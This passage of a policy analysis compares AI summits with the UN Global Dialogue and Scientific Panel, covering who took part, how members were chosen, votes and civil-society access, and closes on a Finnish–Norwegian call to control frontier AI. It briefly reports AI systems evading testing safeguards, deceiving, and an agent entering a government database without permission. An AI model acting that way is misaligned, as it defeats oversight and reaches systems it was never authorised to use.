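Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes starting security work with an even smaller group. British and American institutes would test frontier models together before release, then bring in allied countries with leading roles in AI. A country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help them build a common understanding of the risks.

This would protect sensitive information better than a summit could, but it would depend heavily on American priorities. The US government renamed its institute in 2025 and gave it the added task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, Kraus reported. Smaller nations would have to rely on others to warn them about a dangerous model, and would have no say in how much they were told.

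An international governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing about the summits was that they continued, because governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something bad happened by 2029. A small core of countries could probably respond faster than a meeting of 190, but it would need a way to bring in others at short notice, since the first country to notice a serious incident might not be a member.

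## How does a UN-led process differ from a summit?

The government that hosts an AI summit chooses the guests, the subjects and the format, and the next host can change all three. The Global Dialogue follows rules that UN member states negotiated beforehand, and every member state may attend. The results differ less, because neither process has produced anything that legally binds a government or a company. Surprisingly, governments have less say over the UN's Scientific Panel than over the scientific report that came out of the summits.

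### The two designs side by side

| | Summit series | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the meeting | A government that volunteers to host | The UN General Assembly |
| Which countries may attend | Those the host invites | All 193 member states |
| Who chairs | The host, sometimes with a partner country | Two ambassadors, one from a developing country and one from a developed country |
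| Who sets the agenda | The host, often after consulting working groups | The co-chairs, who start from seven subjects in the resolution |
| How non-state groups get in | By the host's invitation or accreditation, which changes each time | By registering with the UN, which reviews them |
| How governments decide | Each chooses whether to endorse a declaration | They took no joint decision in 2026, but are to negotiate "common understandings" in 2027 |
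| What text results | A declaration with a list of signatories | A summary by the co-chairs, which no government signs |
| Who pays | Mainly the host | The existing UN budget and voluntary donors |
| What continues between meetings | Some working groups, the network of safety institutes and a scientific report, but no permanent secretariat | A secretariat, the Scientific Panel and consultations |

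Smaller nations probably gain most from the rules on chairing. Each year the President of the General Assembly picks the two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write up the results. The first were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. The Global Network Initiative, in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, interpreted the choice as an effort to move influence away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. Estonia is not much of an outsider, since it belongs to the EU, but neither country is a major AI power.

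The co-chairs for 2027 are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and would struggle to host an event like the New Delhi summit. It would also be ineligible to host under the two-track plan for the summits.

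The co-chairs have less freedom than a summit host, however. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly listed seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- help for countries that lack skills and computing power
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
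- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

A summit host can drop a subject that an earlier host cared about, as happened with frontier safety between Bletchley and New Delhi. The co-chairs of the Dialogue could give safety a short session late in the day, but leaving it out would depart from the resolution.

### What member states agreed in resolution 79/325

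Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in February 2025. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden wanted a modest design. In their *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN, they asked that the Dialogue not lead to negotiated outcomes and that the Panel make no policy recommendations.

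They got most of what they wanted. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, and has no regulatory power. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. It meets for at most two days a year, alongside another UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York.

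The exclusion of military AI became firmer during the talks. In the UN General Assembly's second revised draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, negotiators had applied it to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and they kept that wording in the final text.

The Dialogue's exclusion of military AI may be hard to apply, because investigators often do not know at first who carried out a cyberattack. Participants can discuss a criminal gang using a model to shut down a hospital's computers, but not an army doing the same thing with the same model. Still, the exclusion does not give the summits much of an advantage, because governments discuss military AI mainly in a separate series of meetings.

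#### A summary nobody signs

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET). This was the two ambassadors' judgement of what others had said, so it commits no government to anything.

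A summary does have one advantage over a summit declaration, in that it can record a disagreement without losing signatures. The two co-chairs noted that governments still held different views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the centre's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats negotiating a declaration would more likely have looked for a phrase vague enough to hide the disagreement.

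The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be more demanding. Its co-chairs have to hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments will then be negotiating a shared text, and the UN could have the same trouble reaching consensus as large summits do.

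At the same review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue, so their legal basis is firmer than that of the summits but not permanent.

### Two scientific bodies

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit and covers only the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and set out the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio chooses the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording.

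Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises Bengio. The panel's members comment on drafts, and if they still disagree with a near-final version, they can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. By July 2025 the panel covered 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Its national members still came from countries that Britain had invited to Bletchley in 2023, so that guest list continued to affect who could comment on the evidence. The British government also provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

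The UN's Scientific Panel covers AI's opportunities and wider effects as well as its risks, and it took much longer to create. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) dates an early draft of the resolution to 19 March 2025. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect another 40 people to an advisory committee. In its response to the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, welcomed the 20-expert group as small and agile (ICC, 2025). The negotiators eventually settled on a single panel of 40.

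#### How the UN chose 40 people

The UN ran an open call for Panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the Panel. The UN's telecommunications agency ITU, its digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026, as the sustainable development institute IISD reported, and the General Assembly approved it eight days later.

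Guterres had to consider expertise, region, gender and level of technological development, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and no UN staff could serve. Members have three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries.

"Balanced geographic representation" is a requirement of the resolution, but the balance is only approximate. Sorting the names in the UN's *Panel Members* by the UN's regional groups gives these figures:

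| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

Africa's share is higher than the 13 per cent it had among the New Delhi signatories. But the Western group's share, which in this count includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye, is more than twice the group's share of UN membership.

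A member's nationality is also a poor guide to where they work. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. The only Caribbean member, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, teaches in St. Louis, Missouri. Only two members may be American, but six members of other nationalities hold posts at American universities. An Egyptian professor in Zurich may know Egypt well but could easily miss a problem that a hospital administrator in Cairo sees every week.

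#### Bengio's two positions

On 3 March 2026 the Panel elected Bengio co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio can settle disputes over the summit report on his own, but the resolution gives the Panel's co-chairs no such power.

Having Bengio in both bodies should reduce duplication and the risk that governments hear needlessly contradictory advice. It also makes the bodies less useful as checks on each other, because if he has misjudged a risk, both may repeat the mistake.

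### The vote on the Panel

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote. The United States could have asked for a vote but didn't. At the same meeting, according to the UN record, it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against.

Six months later the US delegation did request a recorded vote, on appointing the 40 members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN account of the meeting, and another 72 member states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

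The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was overreaching because AI governance lay well outside its remit and expertise, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the United States would not give up control to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticized the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

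The complaint about overreach seems weak against the Panel, because the Panel summarises research and cannot set rules. It would be stronger against the "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI that some developing countries want next. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, repeated the bloc's call for these frameworks.

The concern about authoritarian influence is slightly better supported. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one, Andrei Neznamov, is a Russian who works for the bank Sberbank. Ukraine abstained, citing his links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. But three members could not dictate a report that needs broad support among all 40.

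The complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN published its criteria and the dates of the call, but its public explanation does not show why it chose these 40 people over more than 2,500 others. Selection for the summit report is no more transparent, since Bengio picks the writers himself.

Several governments that supported the Panel had conditions too. China wanted it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) as a core issue. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

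### What the Panel published, and how independent it is

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Its main warning, according to the UN's summary (2026), is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety.

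Bengio said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. These concerns are close to those of the Bletchley summit, and they came from a Panel with members from every region of the UN. This is some evidence against the claim that wide participation dilutes attention to severe risks. The evidence is limited because the Panel's members are experts who do not have to protect a government's industrial policy. The four areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary do not mention frontier models.

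Some researchers thought the emphasis on frontier AI had gone too far. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that the members covered the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems in much less depth. They noted that the priorities matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members, and that the report did not explain how the Panel had ranked its topics. Dignum was not opposed to the idea of the Panel, having served on the advisory body that first proposed it.

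#### Independence from governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for a scientific body of this kind. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They do none of this for the AI Panel, whose findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN. The resolution also gives governments no role in approving the findings.

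Richer countries won the dispute over the UN's AI Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The Global North fiercely opposed any route for government influence.

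Keeping governments out can make them less willing to accept the Panel's conclusions. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a UN report with deep involvement from member states. A minister who had approved a sentence about inadequate safeguards would find it awkward to dismiss it a month later, but ministers do not approve the Panel's report.

Governments were also wary of the UN itself. According to Oweke, its agencies compete for mandates and money, and member states did not want the digital technology office in charge of the secretariat, so they chose to draw on agencies across the UN. The office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation, since the office has its own policy goals.

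#### Independence from companies and donors

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The Panel probably benefits from having some people who know how companies build models, but readers also need to know about these members' interests, and the rules only partly ensure that. Candidates must disclose every conflict of interest when they apply and keep the information up to date. An earlier draft of the rules only encouraged this. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the preliminary report.

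Funding raises a similar problem. Member states gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget. They asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. The preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund as funders. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding. They suggested a pooled fund, so that nobody could connect one donor's money to a particular piece of work.

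*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the allegation is right, such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding. Full declarations of interests would make that much easier to judge.

The invitation-only summit process was clearer than the universal UN process about how it handled disagreement among experts. The British government published the rules for the summit report in February 2024, about three months before the report's first version, and they explained who would decide when experts disagreed. UN member states left the Panel to write its own rules. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) represents a "broad consensus" among the Panel's members, though no member has to endorse every point, and it does not identify which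 points were disputed.

### Is the UN legitimate but slow?

The UN was slow to start. In September 2024, member states decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Dialogue first met almost 22 months later. The UK government held the Bletchley summit less than six months after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed the idea with the heads of AI companies.

But most of that delay came before the Panel existed. Its members published their preliminary report 17 weeks after their first meeting. The summit report took about six months from the Bletchley announcement to an interim version, and almost 15 months to a full one. The Panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027, 14 months after it first met, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The Panel avoids much of that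 time because governments do not approve its text. It can also publish short briefs between annual reports.

The Dialogue has a good claim to legitimacy in the sense of fair procedure, since all 193 governments may attend and none has to please a host. Its claim is weaker if legitimacy means acceptance by the states that matter most for frontier AI. The United States rejects the UN's role, and the process most needs its cooperation because American companies build many of the leading models.

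### Are summits quick but exclusive?

Summits can be quick to organise, but they have become less frequent. The gap between summits was about six months before Seoul, nine before Paris and 12 before New Delhi, and it will be 16 before Geneva in June 2027. The Dialogue has to meet every year, so it will have met twice before the Geneva summit opens.

Promises made at one summit are followed up only if the next host wants to do so. Ministers in Seoul planned to set risk thresholds, but the French government had other priorities, and the Paris statement set none. UN officials can at least point to a resolution when they ask governments to continue what they started, although governments can ignore a resolution too.

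The criticism that summits are exclusive applies much more to Bletchley than to New Delhi, where the Indian government wanted as many signatures as it could get. A summit host can include as many countries as the UN does. But unlike in a UN-led process, countries have no right to take part, so a small state that attended one summit may not be invited to the next.

### Does one vote per state mean equal influence?

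The rule of one vote per state had little direct effect on the Dialogue in 2026 because governments did not vote on its summary. They do vote in the General Assembly, where the votes on AI show that votes and influence can be only loosely connected.

In 2025, the bloc of developing countries had 134 members, over two-thirds of the General Assembly, and could have outvoted everyone else on the Panel's design. It still gave up the channel it wanted for governments to guide the Panel. A resolution that richer countries had voted against would have been much less useful, particularly since the Panel would rely on voluntary donations. Iraq's representative said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility".

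The United States, by contrast, lost a 2026 vote by 115 votes but gave up very little, because the Panel cannot give orders to American companies.

A member state can lose its vote in the Assembly if it owes at least two years of contributions. On the day of the Panel vote, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to fall below that limit.

A formal right to take part is still useful to a small state. Its ambassador can attend without an invitation, speak on the record and join a bloc that shares the work of negotiating. But the bloc usually speaks through one representative, so a small island that wants a rule on compensation must first persuade other developing countries to make that rule one of their priorities.

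### Are UN meetings less open to civil society?

Only governments make the formal decisions at the UN, but civil society seems to have more access to the UN Dialogue than to summits. The resolution opens the Dialogue's plenary to "all relevant stakeholders", and over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Bletchley summit had about 100 places in total.

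The UN also gave non-state participants an active role. At the launch event in September 2025, organisers placed their statements among those of governments, according to UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*. For the Dialogue, the UN invited non-state participants to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, and a UN transcript shows that Rebecca Finlay, who did not represent a government, co-chaired one. Anyone can read the written submissions on the UN website for the Dialogue, whereas the summit organisers do not seem to have released the comments they received on their drafts.

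The UN reviewed non-government participants before admitting them, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The resolution does not guarantee them any speaking time. In April 2026, 32 organisations wrote to the co-chairs in *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for at least half of the discussion time, a civil society liaison to help with the summary, a published explanation of how the co-chairs had used each contribution, and help with visas and travel.

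The location of UN meetings can make the process less open. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that meetings in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers. Many civil society delegates to the 2027 Dialogue, for example, will need a visa from the United States, which voted against the Panel. The summits have moved between countries, and New Delhi was easier to reach for many people in South Asia.

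Summits can also involve civil society more closely than the UN has so far. In the Paris working group on governance, civil society organisations met with officials and companies for months before the event. For the 2027 Dialogue, the resolution requires the co-chairs to take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but it leaves the agreement on "common understandings" to governments. A charity could therefore speak in the plenary in New York but be excluded from the negotiations over the text.

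## Did the first UN dialogue widen participation?

More governments took part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, than in any of the AI summits. It is much less clear that the newcomers influenced the co-chairs' summary, and the meeting had led to little by late November.

### Who came

More than 3,000 participants took part in the dialogue, according to the co-chairs' summary. They included delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations, such as companies, charities and international bodies, CADE reported.

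Rein Tammsaar, one of the two co-chairs, gave three other totals in three days. On the first day, he told reporters there were more than 4,000 participants, according to the UN's *Media stakeout* (2026). In his closing speech, he spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The next day, he told a civil society meeting that 2,200 people from over 100 countries had taken part, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The two higher totals probably count people who registered, including some who never came. The 2,200 figure is harder to explain. For countries, 163 is the safest figure because the UN still uses it in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its announcement of the next session.

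About 30 of the 193 countries entitled to attend sent no delegation. Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were taking part, according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, and Brookings also counted all 193 as participants. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the UN had not been able to accommodate every member state, and mentioned efforts to pay for those who could not afford to travel.

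Even so, 163 is well above 118, the highest figure for New Delhi. The comparison makes the UN look a little better than it should, because most governments already keep diplomats in Geneva and could take part without paying for flights or sending anyone who worked on AI.

The United States attended, although Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab wrote of its "absence" in their assessment for the Global Network Initiative. According to Brookings, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Over 60 ministers came, so sending an adviser suggests that the American government gave the meeting a low priority.

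### The claim about 111 countries

At the Barbados summit in November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. The UN's news service reported the figure without defining it or listing the countries.

Taken literally, the claim cannot be right. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI with the support of all its members. In July 2025 participants from around 170 countries attended an AI Governance Dialogue held in Geneva by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Those participants included companies, academics and charities, so the number of governments was probably lower, but it is hard to see how 111 countries could have missed every such event.

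Guterres may have used a narrower test, such as the 2024 finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI initiatives. UN diplomats still quote that number. iAfrica's *Morocco's UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance* reported that Morocco's ambassador used it before the Geneva meeting. But the figure of 118 is hard to reconcile with the count of 111 newcomers. If all 111 were among the 118, then only seven of the 118 missed the Dialogue, and the other 23 absent countries came from the 75 that had joined at least one initiative. It would be strange if the countries with more experience of AI diplomacy, and usually more money, had been much more likely to stay away.

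The official lists of summit signatories give a better estimate. Of the UN's 193 members, 97 have endorsed at least one of the four main summit texts and 96 have endorsed none. Even if all 97 went to Geneva, 66 of the 163 delegations there must have come from countries that had never endorsed a summit text. The number of such countries at the Dialogue is therefore between 66 and 96, though the minimum is slightly lower if the 163 include observers such as the Vatican. Some of these countries may have attended a summit without signing anything. The Dialogue reached many governments that had not endorsed a summit text, but probably fewer than 111.

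### Two days of speeches

The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for statements on the first day, after the opening ceremony and the Scientific Panel's presentation of its report. A mixed group of speakers then had an hour. Governments had another 90 minutes on the second afternoon, for a total of three and a half hours, or about 77 seconds for each of the 163 delegations. Egriselda López, the other co-chair, recalled a delegate from a small country who had said they were there "not to be a footnote". She said at the close that she hoped for more time to hear all the speakers.

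Between the plenaries, participants met in four thematic discussions. The co-chairs had grouped the seven subjects in the UN resolution into these four clusters:

- AI's opportunities and its wider social, economic and cultural effects
- gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and compatibility between national approaches
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

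The first two ran at the same time, so a delegation of one had to choose between them.

Governments shared leadership of these discussions with other groups. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety cluster with Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. A transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* shows that staff from UN bodies acted as facilitators.

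Civil society speakers also addressed ministers directly, whereas the organisers in New Delhi had kept civil society out on the day of the leaders' speeches. Diana Mosquera of Diversa, a technology research organisation in Ecuador, joined heads of state and ministers on the panel about opportunities. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote in the final plenary for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups with members in over 60 countries. In the text published by APC (2026), he thanked the organisers for the space but said he felt "a bit uneasy". He said governments were still struggling to get internet governance right and were now under great pressure to jump to designing institutions for AI. He wanted them to learn from older UN processes such as the Internet Governance Forum, where governments and other groups had worked together for years.

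Being able to speak at the dialogue did not guarantee an exchange with other participants. In April, six digital rights groups had asked for direct exchanges instead of one-way speeches, according to one of them, Global Partners Digital (2026). After the meeting, five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs' commitment to including different groups, but found in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants still had few chances to engage with one another. *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (Mosquera, 2026) says the best exchanges often took place at the side events, where people could sit at smaller tables.

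López said Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing or barely represented, and partly blamed language barriers. Money was another obstacle. The Heinrich Böll Foundation in Washington paid for some civil society experts from the Global South to travel to Geneva and stay for up to three nights, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. This meant that a private donor chose some of the speakers for poorer countries.

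Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue as "partly open", its middle category, for processes where civil society faces moderate barriers. That seems about right, because the organisations that reached Geneva had better access to governments than at most of the summits, but getting there depended heavily on funding, and the crowded list of speakers made it hard to be heard.

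### From 1,500 submissions to four areas of agreement

People could also contribute without going to Geneva. The co-chairs spent about six months consulting governments and others, online and at regional meetings, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. They praised the co-chairs for asking how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing meetings.

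Brookings reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

The four areas of convergence in the co-chairs' September summary, as set out by UN ODET, were:

- AI could do a great deal for development and people's lives, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
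- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered at every stage of AI's life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

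The governments' top priority takes up the whole of the second area and part of the first. Safety has no area of its own, although it was the subject of one of the four clusters and the first choice of most other groups. The list mentions risks in general but omits testing before release, incident reporting and loss of control. It also omits AI's environmental impact, which Tammsaar called a core question in his closing speech.

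The five coalitions published their requests on 31 July, more than five weeks before the summary came out. Their main requests can be compared with the four areas:

| What the coalitions wanted the summary to include | Closest match in the four areas |
|---|---|
| A statement that international human rights law already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered" |
| Human rights checks by states and companies before harm occurs | None |
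| Bans or moratoriums on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | None |
| Urgent cooperation on who is liable when AI causes harm | None |
| A precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI | Weighing opportunities against risks |

The full summary is much longer than this list, but a proposal that appears elsewhere in it as one group's opinion would carry less weight than a point on which the co-chairs thought participants were moving toward agreement.

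López and Tammsaar's task was to report where views were converging, and governments did not agree on some of these subjects, so it would be unfair to say the two ignored civil society. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements governments made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Listing a ban on mass surveillance as an area of convergence would have misrepresented that discussion.

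A small country also risks having part of its position left out if it relies only on a bloc's joint statement. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, but in Geneva its own statement dealt with human rights and the bloc's did not.

There is only weak evidence that the extra delegations affected the text. It covers developing countries' main concerns, including the point that access alone is not enough, but access and skills were also central to the New Delhi Declaration, which far fewer governments helped to prepare. There is even less evidence that non-industry voices had an influence. The emphasis on protecting children matches what many of them wanted, but Guterres had also made it a priority in his opening speech, and the G7 had called for a safer digital space for children in June.

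Nobody outside the process can trace the influence of a particular submission. At the civil society meeting on 8 July, participants asked how the organisers selected contributors and used their comments. Several organisations said they had not had a chance to engage, and some called the consultations "more monologue than dialogue".

### What came of it

In July Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods of checking risks. On 24 November he asked the Security Council for the same things in almost the same words, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The repeated request suggests that governments had not agreed on either in the meantime.

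More happened on capacity-building, though much of it had begun before the Dialogue. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will share training and expertise. Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, but in November the fund was still a proposal.

UN agencies also used the meeting to launch an expanded online guide to their AI work. They had found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. A small ministry could use the guide to find help, but member states had asked for this work in a separate UN process on the information society.

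Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the discussion on safety, were more positive about what Geneva achieved. In their Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they described it as providing a roadmap. They want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, developers to publish their safety protocols, and incidents to be clearly monitored and reported. These proposals are concrete, but no government has accepted them as a result of the Dialogue.

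Aneja and Gupta thought the Dialogue's main weakness was that it had no way to turn discussion into action. They argued that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented, and that the UN had no power to make companies or governments address them. They also thought the Dialogue paid too little attention to who was responsible for those harms.

In a Brookings discussion later that month, more than one participant called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see what would happen next. Both views are reasonable. The organisers had two days and no mandate to negotiate an agreement, so ending without an agreement is not a failure in itself. But a government that came to Geneva for the first time has few concrete results from it so far.

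### The second session

The New York session in May 2027 will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, so some delegations can attend both in one trip. It may be the last session, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more meeting, as participants in the Brookings discussion noted. The Geneva summit follows seven weeks later, and the five coalitions want stronger links between the two processes.

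Several of their other requests would take few resources to meet. They want organisers to tell speakers when they are on the list, and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also want people who cannot travel, or who attend but don't get to speak, to have a way to contribute. Mosquera asked for agendas and documents well in advance, and for regional consultations in several languages between sessions.

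Other requests need money or political agreement. Aneja and Gupta proposed recurring regional meetings with the resources to influence the agenda over time, and formal ways for evidence from affected communities to reach the final recommendations. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay called for a trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil society groups attend. They also wanted a formal channel between the Scientific Panel and the diplomats who will negotiate in New York. New York University's Center on International Cooperation similarly advised the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work to structure the session. Because the Panel warned about safeguards, that could help bring safety back onto the list.

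Commentators agree less on what governments should try to negotiate. The legal scholars writing for EJIL:Talk! thought access to technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development. Aneja and Gupta were wary of that focus, arguing that treating access as plainly good avoids the questions of who profits from AI and whether it works well enough to be worth adopting.

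Civil society participants at the July meeting suggested starting with a short list of prohibitions, such as a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and finding signatories within a year. Governments that disagree about human rights law might still accept that ban. It would probably do little about the dangers of frontier models, but it would give the smaller delegations in New York a specific text to amend.

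## What have smaller states asked for when they took the lead?

In the autumn of 2026, two small European countries drafted an international call for the control of frontier AI, and a Caribbean island co-hosted a summit on AI safety. The governments involved asked for stricter rules than any of the four earlier summits had produced, and for help to test and use AI at home. They disagreed about whether the rules or the help mattered more. Few of them have much power over the companies they want to control.

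### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Neither country had taken part in the Bletchley summit. Their text takes up about a page in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and contains three requests:

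- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

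The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face that summer fits this description. Two days after the launch, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

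"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the call, but the leaders addressed that request to companies. Only a government can make every company test all its models, and the leaders did not promise to pass any laws. They were also cautious about the institution, asking UN members only to "explore" it. Its third task, the most unusual, would require somebody to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, probably before its release, and tell the institution in time for governments to meet.

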